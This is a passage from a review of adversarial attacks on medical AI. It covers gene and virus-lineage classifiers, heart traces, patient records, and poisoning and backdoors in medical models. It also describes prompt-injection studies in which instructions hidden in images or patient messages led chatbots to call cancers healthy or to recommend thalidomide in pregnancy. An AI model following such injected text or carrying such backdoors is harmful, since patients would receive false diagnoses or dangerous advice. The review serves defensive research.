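The attacker can thus make a few large changes instead of many small ones. The liver result for scAnnotatR is the most worrying medically, since 28 modest changes caused immune cells to be classified as cancer cells. In most of the other results, the model confused related cell types, which may matter little to a diagnosis.

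The team judged whether a change was noticeable by looking at the plots biologists normally use, a heatmap of the most distinctive genes and a map that places similar cells close together. Both looked normal after some attacks, so a biologist glancing at them might miss the change. But software could compare every gene with its expected range, which would make a large change to three genes easy to find.

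### Virus lineages

During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories sorted virus genomes into named lineages to track how the virus spread. The most popular software for this was pangolin, and *Assignment of epidemiological lineages in an emerging pandemic using the pangolin tool* reports that users had submitted nearly two million genomes to its web version. According to *Computational strategies to combat COVID-19*, a hospital could use pangolin to rule out transmission between its patients, because two patients infected with different lineages did not catch the virus from each other.

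Nextstrain's *Nextclade as pango lineage classifier* describes Pangolin's two methods. PangoLEARN is a decision tree trained on labelled genomes. It runs a series of checks on the letters at particular positions, and each result determines the next check. UShER places the new genome on the virus's family tree where it fits with the fewest extra mutations.

Meiseles, Motro and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of pangolin SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignment to adversarial attack*, attacked pangoLEARN. They often needed to change only two or three letters in a genome of about 30,000. They succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for lineages that health authorities had not designated variants of concern. A decision tree is easy to attack this way because changing a letter at one of the positions it tests can send the genome down a different branch, whatever the other letters are.

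The attack almost never worked on variants of concern. Pangolin handled those lineages with UShER and Scorpio, neither of which is based on machine learning. The lineages that mattered most to health authorities were therefore the best protected, although an attack might still hide an outbreak of a lineage that nobody yet considers dangerous. Meiseles and colleagues designed their attack for pangoLEARN, so its failure does not show how well UShER would resist an attack designed for it. Such an attack would probably need more changes, because UShER uses the whole genome and an altered copy would still fit best near its true relatives.

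*SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignments using phylogenetic placement/UShER* (2024) compared how well the two methods assign ordinary genomes to lineages and found that UShER did better. UShER also seems harder to attack, though in machine learning the more accurate method is not always the harder one to attack.

### Several kinds of molecular data at once

Some cancer models combine different kinds of measurements from one patient. In *Adversary-Aware Multimodal Neural Networks for Cancer Susceptibility Prediction from Multiomics Data*, Karim, Islam and colleagues (2022) used three kinds: gene expression, the number of copies of each stretch of DNA, and the levels of microRNAs, short molecules that reduce the activity of other genes. Their network compresses each kind of data into a shorter list of numbers, joins the lists and predicts the type of cancer.

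Karim and colleagues defined robustness as predictions staying stable under small variations in the input, whatever causes the variation. They attacked the model, retrained it on attacked inputs and added a step to identify suspicious ones. The model recognised cancer types with an average precision of 0.9625 and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.8453 (0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction). They measured its resistance to attack with separate robustness scores, on which it did better than existing models.

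Combining data types could make an attack harder. Extra copies of a gene tend to raise its expression, so an attacker who changed only the expression data might leave a mismatch that a careful check would find. But a definition of robustness that allows any small numerical change does not account for this relationship, and it includes many profiles that could not occur in a patient. Few researchers have studied such questions, and a survey by Chang and colleagues lists only three evasion studies of multi-omics diagnosis.

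### Language models for genes and proteins

A genomic language model learns from huge numbers of sequences to predict hidden letters from the letters around them, much as a text model predicts missing words. Such models can help judge whether a patient's mutation causes disease. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *SafeGenes*, attacked models that make this judgement for inherited heart diseases. The models read proteins, whose letters stand for amino acids, and compare the normal protein with the mutated one:

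λ = |PLL(normal) − PLL(mutated)|.

PLL is the sum, over all positions, of the log probability the model gives to the amino acid actually there. A harmful mutation should make the protein look much less likely. The model turns λ into a probability of disease, 2/(1 + e^(−λ)) − 1, so an attack that reduces λ from 3 to 1 would lower that probability from about 0.91 to 0.46.

Zhan and Moore used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.01. The AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78 for mutations linked to arrhythmia. For mutations linked to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, they report a fall from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another, but don't explain the difference. They also placed ten calculated embeddings in front of each sequence to make harmless mutations look harmful, which lowered the AUROC by up to ten points.

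Neither attack seems practical. Both change the model's internal numbers, and the altered numbers need not correspond to any amino acid, so a dishonest laboratory could not submit them as a patient's sequence. The attacker would have to control the software that runs the model, and could then change the model's answer directly. Zhan and Moore write in one place that they updated the model itself during the second attack, and in another that they updated only the added embeddings. If they did update the model, the experiment was closer to tampering with its parameters than to evasion.

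Luo and colleagues attacked the DNA sequences themselves. They tested four attacks on five DNA models across 26 datasets, where the task was mostly to predict whether a stretch of DNA has a certain function, such as switching on a nearby gene. They measured success as the relative drop in accuracy, so a 99% success rate would take a model from 80% accuracy to 0.8%. BertAttack and TextFooler, which were designed to fool text models by swapping words, had average success rates of 99.0% and 94.7%. FIMBA, the only one of the four designed for genomic data, reached 37.1%.

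These rates probably overstate the models' weakness. The word-swapping methods are designed to preserve the meaning of an English sentence, but they cannot check whether altered DNA still has the same function. Luo and colleagues found that the attacks frequently changed biologically important regions and took this as a sign that the models had learned meaningful features. It may equally mean that some altered sequences had lost their function, in which case the model was right to change its prediction. Their main comparison also reports success rates without the number of letters each attack changed.

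### Who could alter the data

A patient can submit someone else's blood but cannot choose the activity of 28 genes in it. People who handle the files after sequencing could change the recorded values. A laboratory employee could edit a table of counts in minutes. A hospital that sends samples to an outside sequencing company receives only files back. If the hospital runs the classifier itself, the company could alter those files to influence the diagnosis without seeing the model. A laboratory that also runs the classifier and writes the report could falsify a result more easily by changing the report directly.

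Public repositories are more exposed because many people can contribute to them. Meiseles and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fake an outbreak or hide one. To fake one, an attacker could instead upload copies of real genomes from the relevant lineage, without attacking the model. Hiding an outbreak is a better reason for an adversarial attack, because the altered genome stays almost accurate and only its automatic label is wrong. But the attacker would need to control most of the genomes from that outbreak.

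False entries can also spread from one database to another. In *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*, Dumitras and Pop describe this happening with accidental errors, such as contaminated sequences and wrongly named species. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) adds that developers cannot filter out corrupted DNA by reading it, as they might with text, which matters most when the entries become training data.

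The best protection may be to compare the finished genome with the sequencing machine's raw output. That output contains many overlapping fragments, and a letter that somebody typed into the finished genome will not appear in them. A table of gene-expression counts can be checked the same way if the hospital or repository keeps the raw files and somebody recounts from them.

### Security or ordinary variation

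Fievet and colleagues argue that their tests are useful even if nobody ever attacks a classifier. Gene expression varies for technical reasons, such as how a laboratory prepared the cells, and processing errors can produce aberrant values. A classifier that changes its answer when one gene's expression changes within its normal range is unreliable, whether or not the change was deliberate. Their results also support practical steps such as removing outliers before classification, which would have stopped most of the single-gene attacks on the neural network.

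Attacks can also help show what a classifier has learned. Changing the activity value recorded for the gene CAMKK2 made the neural network mistake T cells for monocytes. The gene's activity did not differ significantly between the two cell types, so an ordinary statistical comparison would not have singled it out. The result could be a clue to biology, or the network could be relying on noise, and only further experiments could settle which.

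This case is stronger than the case for a security threat, but an attack is an odd measure of technical variation. Differences between laboratories usually shift the expression values of many genes at once, and would rarely switch on just one gene in one cell type. Because an attack searches for the worst change, a classifier can fail the test and still work well in practice. Fievet and colleagues also took their training and test cells from the same datasets, which leaves out differences between laboratories. Running the same samples through two laboratories and comparing the classifier's labels would measure the effect of those differences directly.

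*SUP*, a method for carrying sequencing uncertainty through to later analyses, generates many versions of a virus genome that are consistent with the sequencing machine's error rates. Its developers ran pangoLEARN, which assigns SARS-CoV-2 genomes to lineages, on these versions and concluded that the tool's assignments were overconfident. SARS-CoV-2 also acquires two or three mutations in an ordinary month, about as many as Meiseles and colleagues often needed for their attack, though theirs were in the positions that did the most damage.

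## Attacks on models that read heart traces, patient records and clinical text

A cardiologist can see at a glance whether a heart trace looks real, so an attacker who alters one has to avoid shapes that no heart produces. Someone who alters a patient's record has to avoid impossible combinations of entries, such as a pregnancy in a male patient. Models that follow written instructions allow a cruder attack, in which someone tells the model what to report by hiding a sentence in a document or image.

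### Smooth changes to a heart trace

Each step of a PGD attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG) moves every point of the trace up or down by the same amount, until many points reach the upper or lower limit of the perturbation budget. In an image, changes like these look like faint grain. In an ECG, which is a single line, a run of points at the upper limit followed by a run at the lower limit produces the flat tops and vertical edges of a square wave. *ECGadv* (2019) also concludes that attacks on images do not carry over directly to ECGs.

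Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, avoided the square waves by smoothing the perturbation. Their preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), sets out the method. The attacker searches for a list θ with one number for each point in time, but adds a smoothed version of it to the trace:

x′ = x + (1/m) · (θ ⊛ K₁ + θ ⊛ K₂ + … + θ ⊛ Kₘ).

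The symbol ⊛ means replacing each number with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Each K is a set of weights that are largest in the middle and shrink towards both ends. The team used five such sets, between 5 and 19 points wide, and averaged the results. For example, if θ jumps from 10, 10, 10 to −10, −10, −10, a plain three-point average makes it pass through 10, 3.3, −3.3 and −10, so the vertical edge becomes a slope.

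Smoothing a finished perturbation would weaken it. For example, a pattern that alternates between 10 and −10 at every point would shrink to a third of its size. Han and colleagues therefore included the smoothing in each step of the search. They computed the loss for the trace with the smoothed perturbation added, then adjusted θ, which steered the search towards patterns that still work after smoothing. The search started from the result of 20 ordinary PGD steps and ran for 40 more.

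The attack targeted a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a public competition in 2017. The network sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes, the kind a smartwatch makes, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm linked to stroke), other rhythms and noise. The team used 8,528 recordings, each 9 to about 60 seconds long, and kept 10% for testing. The network's accuracy was 88%. The attack, which had full access to the network, changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. It aimed to have atrial fibrillation classified as normal, while any wrong answer counted for the other classes. Medical Xpress (2020) described the 74% as normal traces mistaken for atrial fibrillation, which does not match the preprint.

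Two specialists, one an expert in heart rhythms, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they judged that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same diagnosis, so the attack rarely changed what a doctor would conclude. They also tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs for each method, and succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with smoothing.

Han and colleagues call the smoothed traces indistinguishable from the originals, which is slightly too strong. The two specialists scored 65% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%, so they could probably see some difference. But they had the original next to the altered trace, which a doctor in a clinic would not.

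The attack also worked despite some added noise, so an attacker would not have to control every point exactly. The team made 1,000 versions of one altered trace by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. With similar noise, the attack still worked on 87.6% of the recordings where it had originally succeeded.

Medical Xpress reports that the researchers thought the attack would be difficult to repeat on a real device because it needs direct access to the data. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) notes that earlier ECG attacks were software simulations and that noise makes it hard to inject a perturbation through a sensor. It proposes "adversarial beats" designed for real signals.

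Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, describe a more practical route, in which malware intercepts the recording before the software analyses it and adds a perturbation that triggers a profitable diagnosis. The paper is mainly about a defence that combines several networks, which they tested with smoothed attacks on hospital-style recordings with 12 leads (voltages measured from different angles) and nine possible classes. Extra leads let a defender check whether the voltages are consistent with each other. The voltage in lead II, for example, should equal the sum of those in leads I and III, and an attack that altered each lead separately would break this rule.

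The harm from a wrong label depends on the heart rhythm. Han and colleagues warn that missing atrial fibrillation may lead to strokes. Wiedeman and Wang, however, cite a randomised trial in which continuous monitoring for atrial fibrillation did not reduce strokes among people at risk. Other abnormal rhythms need immediate treatment, and hiding one would be much more dangerous.

### A few entries in a patient record

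Chang and colleagues list only two studies of evasion attacks on models that predict a patient's risk of disease, and no studies of other attacks on these models.

A record is a table with a row for each visit or hour and a column for each measurement or diagnosis code. Many risk models are recurrent networks, which process the rows in order and carry forward a summary of the earlier ones. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute a slope for every entry, so the fast gradient sign method would work on the numbers. But it would change nearly all of them, and each altered entry is another chance for somebody to notice a discrepancy. It makes more sense to look for a few larger changes:

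minimise f(x + δ) + λ · (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) over δ.

The first term falls as the model's answer moves towards the one the attacker wants, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of change. Changing an entry therefore lowers the total only if the first term falls by more than λ per unit of change, so most entries stay exactly as they were. The Carlini-Wagner penalty on squared changes adds almost nothing for tiny changes, so the solution spreads them over the whole table.

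Suppose a model estimates the risk of death from ten measurements taken every hour for a day, or 240 values, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean. A patient's score is 1, a risk of 73%, and an attacker wants to lower it to −1, a risk of 27%. Each value has a slope, which is the change in the score when that value rises by one standard deviation. If the slopes average 0.02 in size, the attacker can shift all 240 values by 0.42 standard deviations, each in the direction that lowers the score. If three of the values have slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker can instead lower only those three by two standard deviations each, since 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. In a recurrent network, a measurement's slope also depends on when it was taken, so the same false value may affect the score at one hour and hardly change it at another.

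An attacker who alters diagnosis codes has to add, delete or swap whole entries. A record with 60 codes, drawn from 700 in use, allows roughly 42,000 single swaps. An attacker who can query the model can narrow the search by deleting each code in turn, which takes 60 queries and shows which codes matter most. Trying every replacement for the top three takes about 2,100 more queries. Limiting the replacements to 20 related codes for each of the three cuts the total, including the deletions, to 120. This search can miss codes that matter only in combination.

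Someone who knows the data or the patient may still notice the few altered entries. A laboratory keeps its own copy of a blood result, and a doctor treating a very sick patient will question a suddenly normal value, but diagnosis codes in an old record get much less attention.

### Rules for medical plausibility

An attacker can build such checks into PGD by requiring the altered record to obey plausibility rules as well as stay within the budget. After each step, the software moves any record that breaks a rule to a nearby one that obeys it. The rules can only remove options, so the best possible attack with them is never stronger than the best one without them.

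Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked software that chooses each question based on the patient's earlier answers and then predicts whether the patient will die within four years. The data came from 182,630 records in a national health survey. Liu wrote 247 rules, some of which limit a single value while others link several answers. For example, a pregnant patient must be female and aged 15 to 50, and a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease must have smoked or worked with harmful substances.

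The software produced plausible records 97.6% of the time. Six white-box attacks had success rates from 33.08%, for the one-step fast gradient sign method, to 64.70%, for AutoAttack, which combines four methods. As with the malaria classifier, testing only the one-step attack would have made the software look safer than it was. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher.

Some of the rules do not describe real patients well. One caps the upper blood pressure reading at 140 for people under 60, though many people with high blood pressure exceed that. Another requires anyone with diabetes to have a high glucose level, which excludes patients whose treatment works. Others require certain answers to keep their usual correlation, but a correlation can be checked only across a group of patients. The 97.6% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of unaltered records that pass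 the same rules. Measuring how much the rules limit an attacker would also require running the attacks without them.

Rules of this kind also help the defender, since a hospital can reject a record that breaks them. They do not catch plausible lies, such as a smoker's claim never to have smoked, which a person can make without computing gradients.

### Instructions hidden in documents and images

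A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached document as one sequence of text. Developers train it to follow instructions, but nothing in that sequence reliably separates an instruction from text that only looks like one. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this to make the model treat inserted text as an instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts it in something the model will process later, such as a referral letter. Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can also follow instructions written in an image.

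An attacker can use prompt injection without knowing a model's gradients or parameters. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested it with images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, three patients for each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. They asked each model to describe the image, and added an instruction to name the organ but "state it looks healthy". They put the instruction in the written prompt, in the image or in another image sent just before, and made 594 attacks between June and September 2024.

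| Model and version date | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core, May 2024 | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in missed cancers, so their figure of 67% for GPT-4o excludes cancers the model would have missed without the attack.

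Some instructions were in dark grey on a nearly black background, or in tiny letters. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed these about as often as large, clear ones. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of the cancers when the text was dark grey, fewer than with no attack, so it probably could not read the words. The team describes the faint and tiny text as not obvious to people but reports no test with human readers.

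Two simple countermeasures mostly failed. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first copy did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Reminding the models to follow the highest ethical standards cut the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but made no significant difference for the other three.

The models were general-purpose chatbots that missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers unprompted, so no hospital should have relied on them anyway. The study shows that the weakness existed in four products from 2024, but it provides little evidence about a system that a manufacturer has built and tested for one diagnosis.

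### Tests on later models

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) moved from still images to surgical video. They used 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as finding bleeding, polyps or a sponge left in the abdomen. They ran the tests in February 2026, but on models from 2024 and 2025. In the visual attack, a label in the corner of the video imitated another program's output, such as a message that no bleeding had been detected. The table gives accuracy over all tasks.

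| Model and version date | No attack | False statement in the written prompt | Label in the first frame only | Label in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high, April 2025 | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, March 2025 | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

These attacks give the model false information rather than a command, and its answer follows the words instead of the picture. This is partly reasonable for the written prompt, since a surgical assistant might also look less carefully after the surgeon said there was no sponge. The label is more troubling because it overrides visible evidence without appearing to come from the user.

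False labels misled models on clips both with and without bleeding. When the label falsely indicated bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Less conspicuous text usually reduced accuracy less. On clips with real bleeding, a false message that looked like a readout from the operating equipment lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 93% and o4-mini-high's from 80% to 50%. Each figure comes from ten clips shown three times, so small differences mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged the mismatch between the label and the video.

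Text alone can also make a model give dangerous advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Midway through, their software added hidden text to the patient's message. Some of it steered the model towards a doubtful remedy such as ginseng, and some cited invented studies to support a dangerous drug. The models made the harmful recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the attack.

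In October 2025 the team tested a refined version on larger models. The hidden text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but gives only a rough estimate of how often. It also assumed that malicious code in the patient's web browser could rewrite the patient's question. Such code could probably rewrite the reply directly, without manipulating the model.

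A brief search found no clinical test of a model released in 2026. Tests in other fields show large differences between recent models. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions hidden in technical documents had average success rates of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against GPT-4o. Every attempt to make GPT-4o falsify information, the task closest to a false diagnosis, succeeded. For legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports attack success rates of 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and, depending on the software around the model, 9.5% or 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58.1% or 59.1% for GPT-5.4.

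Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that recommended thalidomide five times out of five. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but contestants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful actions at least once. A low rate per attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. None of these figures, medical or otherwise, can replace a test of the model and software that a particular hospital uses today.

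### When the cross-check reads the same words

Developers sometimes combine a language model with other tools, hoping that one will catch the other's mistakes. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested this with software that sorts skin photographs into cancer and non-cancer. One part used BiomedCLIP to find the five most similar images in a reference collection and took a majority vote. The other was a vision-language model that received the photograph and the retrieved images. The team wrote faint text over the lesion that always contradicted the true diagnosis, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy".

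The outcome depended on which of two routine steps came first, cropping the photograph to the lesion or shrinking it. When cropping came first, the letters were about 9 pixels high when they reached BiomedCLIP, large enough to affect the search, and both parts were wrong in 55% of the 344 test images. When the whole photograph was shrunk first, the letters were under 3 pixels high, and both parts were wrong in 35%. Some of these images would have produced errors without any attack. Meaningless text of the same size and contrast did not affect the search in the same way, which suggests that the wording mattered.

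When only two answers are possible, two parts that are both wrong must agree, so comparing them misses the error. The comparison caught only 29% of the cases with an error when the software cropped first, and 57% when it did not. The same problem affects any pair of checks that rely on the same altered picture. The vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, were small, and a stronger model might have ignored the text.

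### What the attacker has to touch

| Data | What the attacker must change | What the attacker must know | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart trace | The digital recording, between the electrodes and the software | The network's parameters, or a good substitute for it | A cardiologist if the changes are jagged; otherwise somebody who compares the file with the device's own copy |
| Patient record | A few entries in the hospital's database, or the patient's own answers | The model's scores or parameters for a calculated attack, nothing for a simple lie | A clinician who knows the patient, the laboratory that measured the value, or software that checks plausibility |
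| Text or images for a language model | Any letter, image or message that the model will process | How to write a convincing sentence | Somebody who reads the whole file, including faint text and hidden characters |

Prompt injection, which places instructions in a model's input, lets more people attack. A patient who could never alter the hospital's copy of a heart trace can write instructions on a photograph before sending it in, and a clinic can put them in white text on the white background of a letter to an insurer. Attackers can also plant false documents in a collection that a model searches for answers, which Tushar, in *Security of Biomedical Large Language Models*, counts among the attacks that are already practical. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also covers a form of poisoning in which attackers alter the text a model learns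 from.

Prompt injection is risky for a fraudster because it leaves evidence. A hidden sentence instructing the insurer's software to approve a claim has no innocent explanation, and anyone who selects all the text in the document can find it. By contrast, a clinic could pass off a slightly altered heart trace as a noisy recording, or a doubtful diagnosis code as a difference of opinion.

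## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Unlike the attacks described so far, which alter the inputs to a trained model, a poisoning attack alters the training data, so the developers train the faulty model themselves. The attacker may mislabel some samples, alter samples but leave their labels correct, or add a trigger to some samples and give them a label of the attacker's choice.

### Wrong labels

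The simplest method is to relabel cases, for example by marking X-rays that show pneumonia as healthy. Suppose that a fraction f of a group of very similar pneumonia X-rays has the wrong label, and that the model gives them all the same score p. With the cross-entropy loss, each correctly labelled image pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, and each wrongly labelled one pushes it down in proportion to p. Training settles where the pushes balance:

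(1 − f)(1 − p) = f · p, which gives p = 1 − f.

With 10% of the labels wrong, the score settles at 0.9. If the cutoff is 0.5, the software keeps reporting pneumonia until more than half of the labels are wrong.

Experiments with random mislabelling fit this calculation. Chang and colleagues flipped labels in the training data of six models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. With 10% of the labels flipped, five of the models lost at most 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracy of the sixth, a decision tree, fell from 86.5% to 77.6%, probably because a tree can grow a separate branch for one mislabelled patient. In another test, they corrupted half the mask area in 10% of the scans used to train a segmentation model. Its Dice coefficient fell by only 0.03, to 0.88.

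Some of the mortality models may have seemed robust because they had little predictive ability even before the attack. When half the labels were wrong, the accuracy of one support vector machine fell from 88.5% to 11.5%. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had predicted survival for every patient before the attack and death for every patient after it.

An attacker can do more harm by concentrating the wrong labels on one diagnosis. If 100 images in a collection of 100,000 show a rare tumour, mislabelling 60 of them could make the model miss most such tumours, while overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a radiologist who looked at those 60 images again would see the mistakes.

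### Correct labels on altered samples

A clean-label attack can survive that check, because every label is right. Suppose the attacker wants a model to miss the cancer in one particular scan, t. They take a healthy patient's scan, b, and look for an altered version x that minimises

‖F(x) − F(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

F(x) is the list of features that the network computes from x. The first term pulls those features towards those of the cancer scan t, the second keeps the image close to the healthy original, and β sets the balance between them. The resulting image looks healthy to a radiologist and is labelled "healthy". A model trained on enough such images learns to classify images with features like those of t as healthy, and so classifies t itself as healthy.

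To do this, the attacker needs the network that computes the features, or a similar one. Getting one is easier when the developers start from public parameters. The attack may fail if training changes the features too much, because x and t may no longer have similar features.

A similar approach is possible with text. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, explains that an attacker can change a language model's answers about a chosen word by adding training examples that mention it. Chang and colleagues class the attack in this study as clean-label.

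### A trigger paired with a label

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the same trigger to a number of training samples and gives them all the target label. A weighted-sum model shows why this works. Let z be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and let w be its weight:

score = (weighted sum of the ordinary features) + w · z.

For clean images z is 0, so w doesn't affect their scores and training on them doesn't change w. The poisoned images all have the target label, so they all push w in the same direction until the trigger outweighs the rest of the image. A deep network has to learn z itself, but it can easily learn filters that respond to a consistent mark.

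The attacker wants the model to be about as accurate as an unpoisoned one on clean data, but to give the attacker's chosen output on triggered data. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which here means the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns the target label.

Ordinary validation normally measures only how the model performs on images without the trigger. If the attacker poisoned the dataset before the developers split it, some triggered images will end up in the hold-out set with false labels. The model will then give those false labels, and the evaluation will count them as correct.

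### Triggers in patient records and heart traces

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, planted a backdoor in models that predict death in intensive care. The data covered 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements for each of 48 hours. All the patients were already in intensive care, although Chang and colleagues describe the models as deciding whether to admit a patient.

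The trigger is a grid of 17 by 48 changes that the attacker adds to a record. Random noise would make a patient's height vary from hour to hour, so Joe and colleagues drew the changes to each measurement from a distribution that follows its usual pattern over time. They limited the size of the changes with the Mahalanobis distance,

d(t) = √(tᵀC⁻¹t),

where t is the list of 48 changes to one measurement and C is a table of how its values at different hours vary together. For example, take two successive hours in which a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both values by 1 gives a distance of about 1.0, while raising one and lowering the other gives about 4.5. The team set the limit at 2, whereas a typical random draw of 48 values would have a distance of 6.9.

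With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger made three kinds of model predict death for an average of 97% of the survivors whose records contained it. The reverse attack, which hides a high risk of death, worked about as well. Performance on clean records hardly changed, and the attack didn't require knowing which model the victim would train.

To use the backdoor on a real patient, an attacker would have to alter about 350 numbers in one record, even if they left missing values unchanged, as the team did (about 57% of the values were missing). This would require malware or lasting access to the database. The team also drew the changes to each measurement separately, which could break the usual relationships between measurements and make the tampering detectable with a plausibility check.

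A trigger in text can be a single word, which makes it easy to insert. *BadCLM* (2024) describes backdoors in four clinical language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

Chang and colleagues attacked a network that classifies heart traces, using a short wave covering 2% of the recording as the trigger and atrial fibrillation as the target label. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the network gave that label to 97.67% of triggered recordings, and its accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% poisoned, the attack's success rate was 0%.

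### Backdoors in shared medical models

An attacker can also download a public model, tamper with it and upload it again for hospitals and researchers to use. In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this on MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model that, like BiomedCLIP, picks the description that best fits an image.

MedCLIP's training procedure makes wrong labels more harmful. Many medical datasets contain images without reports or reports without images, so the procedure pairs every image with all the texts in the same batch that have a similar label. One mislabelled X-ray is therefore matched with many wrong texts instead of one. In support of this explanation, Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor worked poorly when each batch contained a single image and almost perfectly with batches of four or more.

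They strengthened the attack by first tampering with the network that turns images into features. For a clean image, let c and c′ be the features from the original and tampered networks, and for a triggered image let b and b′ be the same. The attack minimises

−5 · cos(c, c′) + cos(b, b′),

averaged over the images. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second changes the features of triggered ones, so the formula contains both of the attacker's aims. Used alone on a ten-class test, this step left clean accuracy at about 54%, compared with 55% for the original model. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 21% with a visible patch and 13% with a spectral trigger, which blends the coarse pattern of an everyday photograph into the X-ray.

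The table shows the results of the full attack on the version of MedCLIP that uses a convolutional network.

| Test images and trigger | Success rate, mislabelled images only | Success rate, network tampered with first | Clean accuracy, network tampered with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, white square | 98.2% | 99.5% | 79.7% |
| COVID-19, spectral trigger | 91.0% | 99.3% | 73.5% |
| Pneumonia, black square | 50.8% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
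| Pneumonia, spectral trigger | 91.6% | 99.2% | 72.4% |

The black square may have had almost no effect. Half of the pneumonia test images showed the disease, so if the team added the square to all of them, a model that ignored it would still give the target label about half the time. Jin and colleagues think the square blended too well into the dark corner of the X-ray.

The amount of poisoned data the attack needed is also unclear, because the paper gives the share of mislabelled images as 0.05% in one place, 0.5% in another and 5% in a third.

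Models of single cells have the same weakness. In *Unveiling potential threats*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked three models that had learned general patterns from large collections of gene expression data. Researchers usually fine-tune such a model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled cells, and Feng and colleagues poisoned that set.

To attack scGPT, the researchers used human pancreas cells and chose the pancreatic polypeptide cell, a hormone-producing type, as the target label. They selected cells of other types, equal in number to 5% of the training set. To add the trigger to each cell, they set every expression value below 2 to zero and randomly changed the other values while keeping the total constant. They then gave these cells the target label. They used the same trigger for scBERT but designed another for GeneFormer, which uses gene rankings instead of expression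 values.

| Model | Accuracy after normal fine-tuning | Accuracy after poisoned fine-tuning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 96.8% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| scBERT | 96.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| GeneFormer | 86.2% | 85.7% | 100% (average over target labels) |

A simple count of each cell's active genes would probably reveal the poisoned cells, although Feng and colleagues consider them well hidden because they were scattered among the normal ones on a map of the cells. The trigger switches off every weakly active gene, so a poisoned cell should have unusually few active genes for its type. Raising the trigger's threshold above 2 generally made the attack more successful but also made the poisoned cells more distinctive.

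The possible attackers include a sequencing company, someone who tampers with a public dataset, and a researcher who alters their own data.
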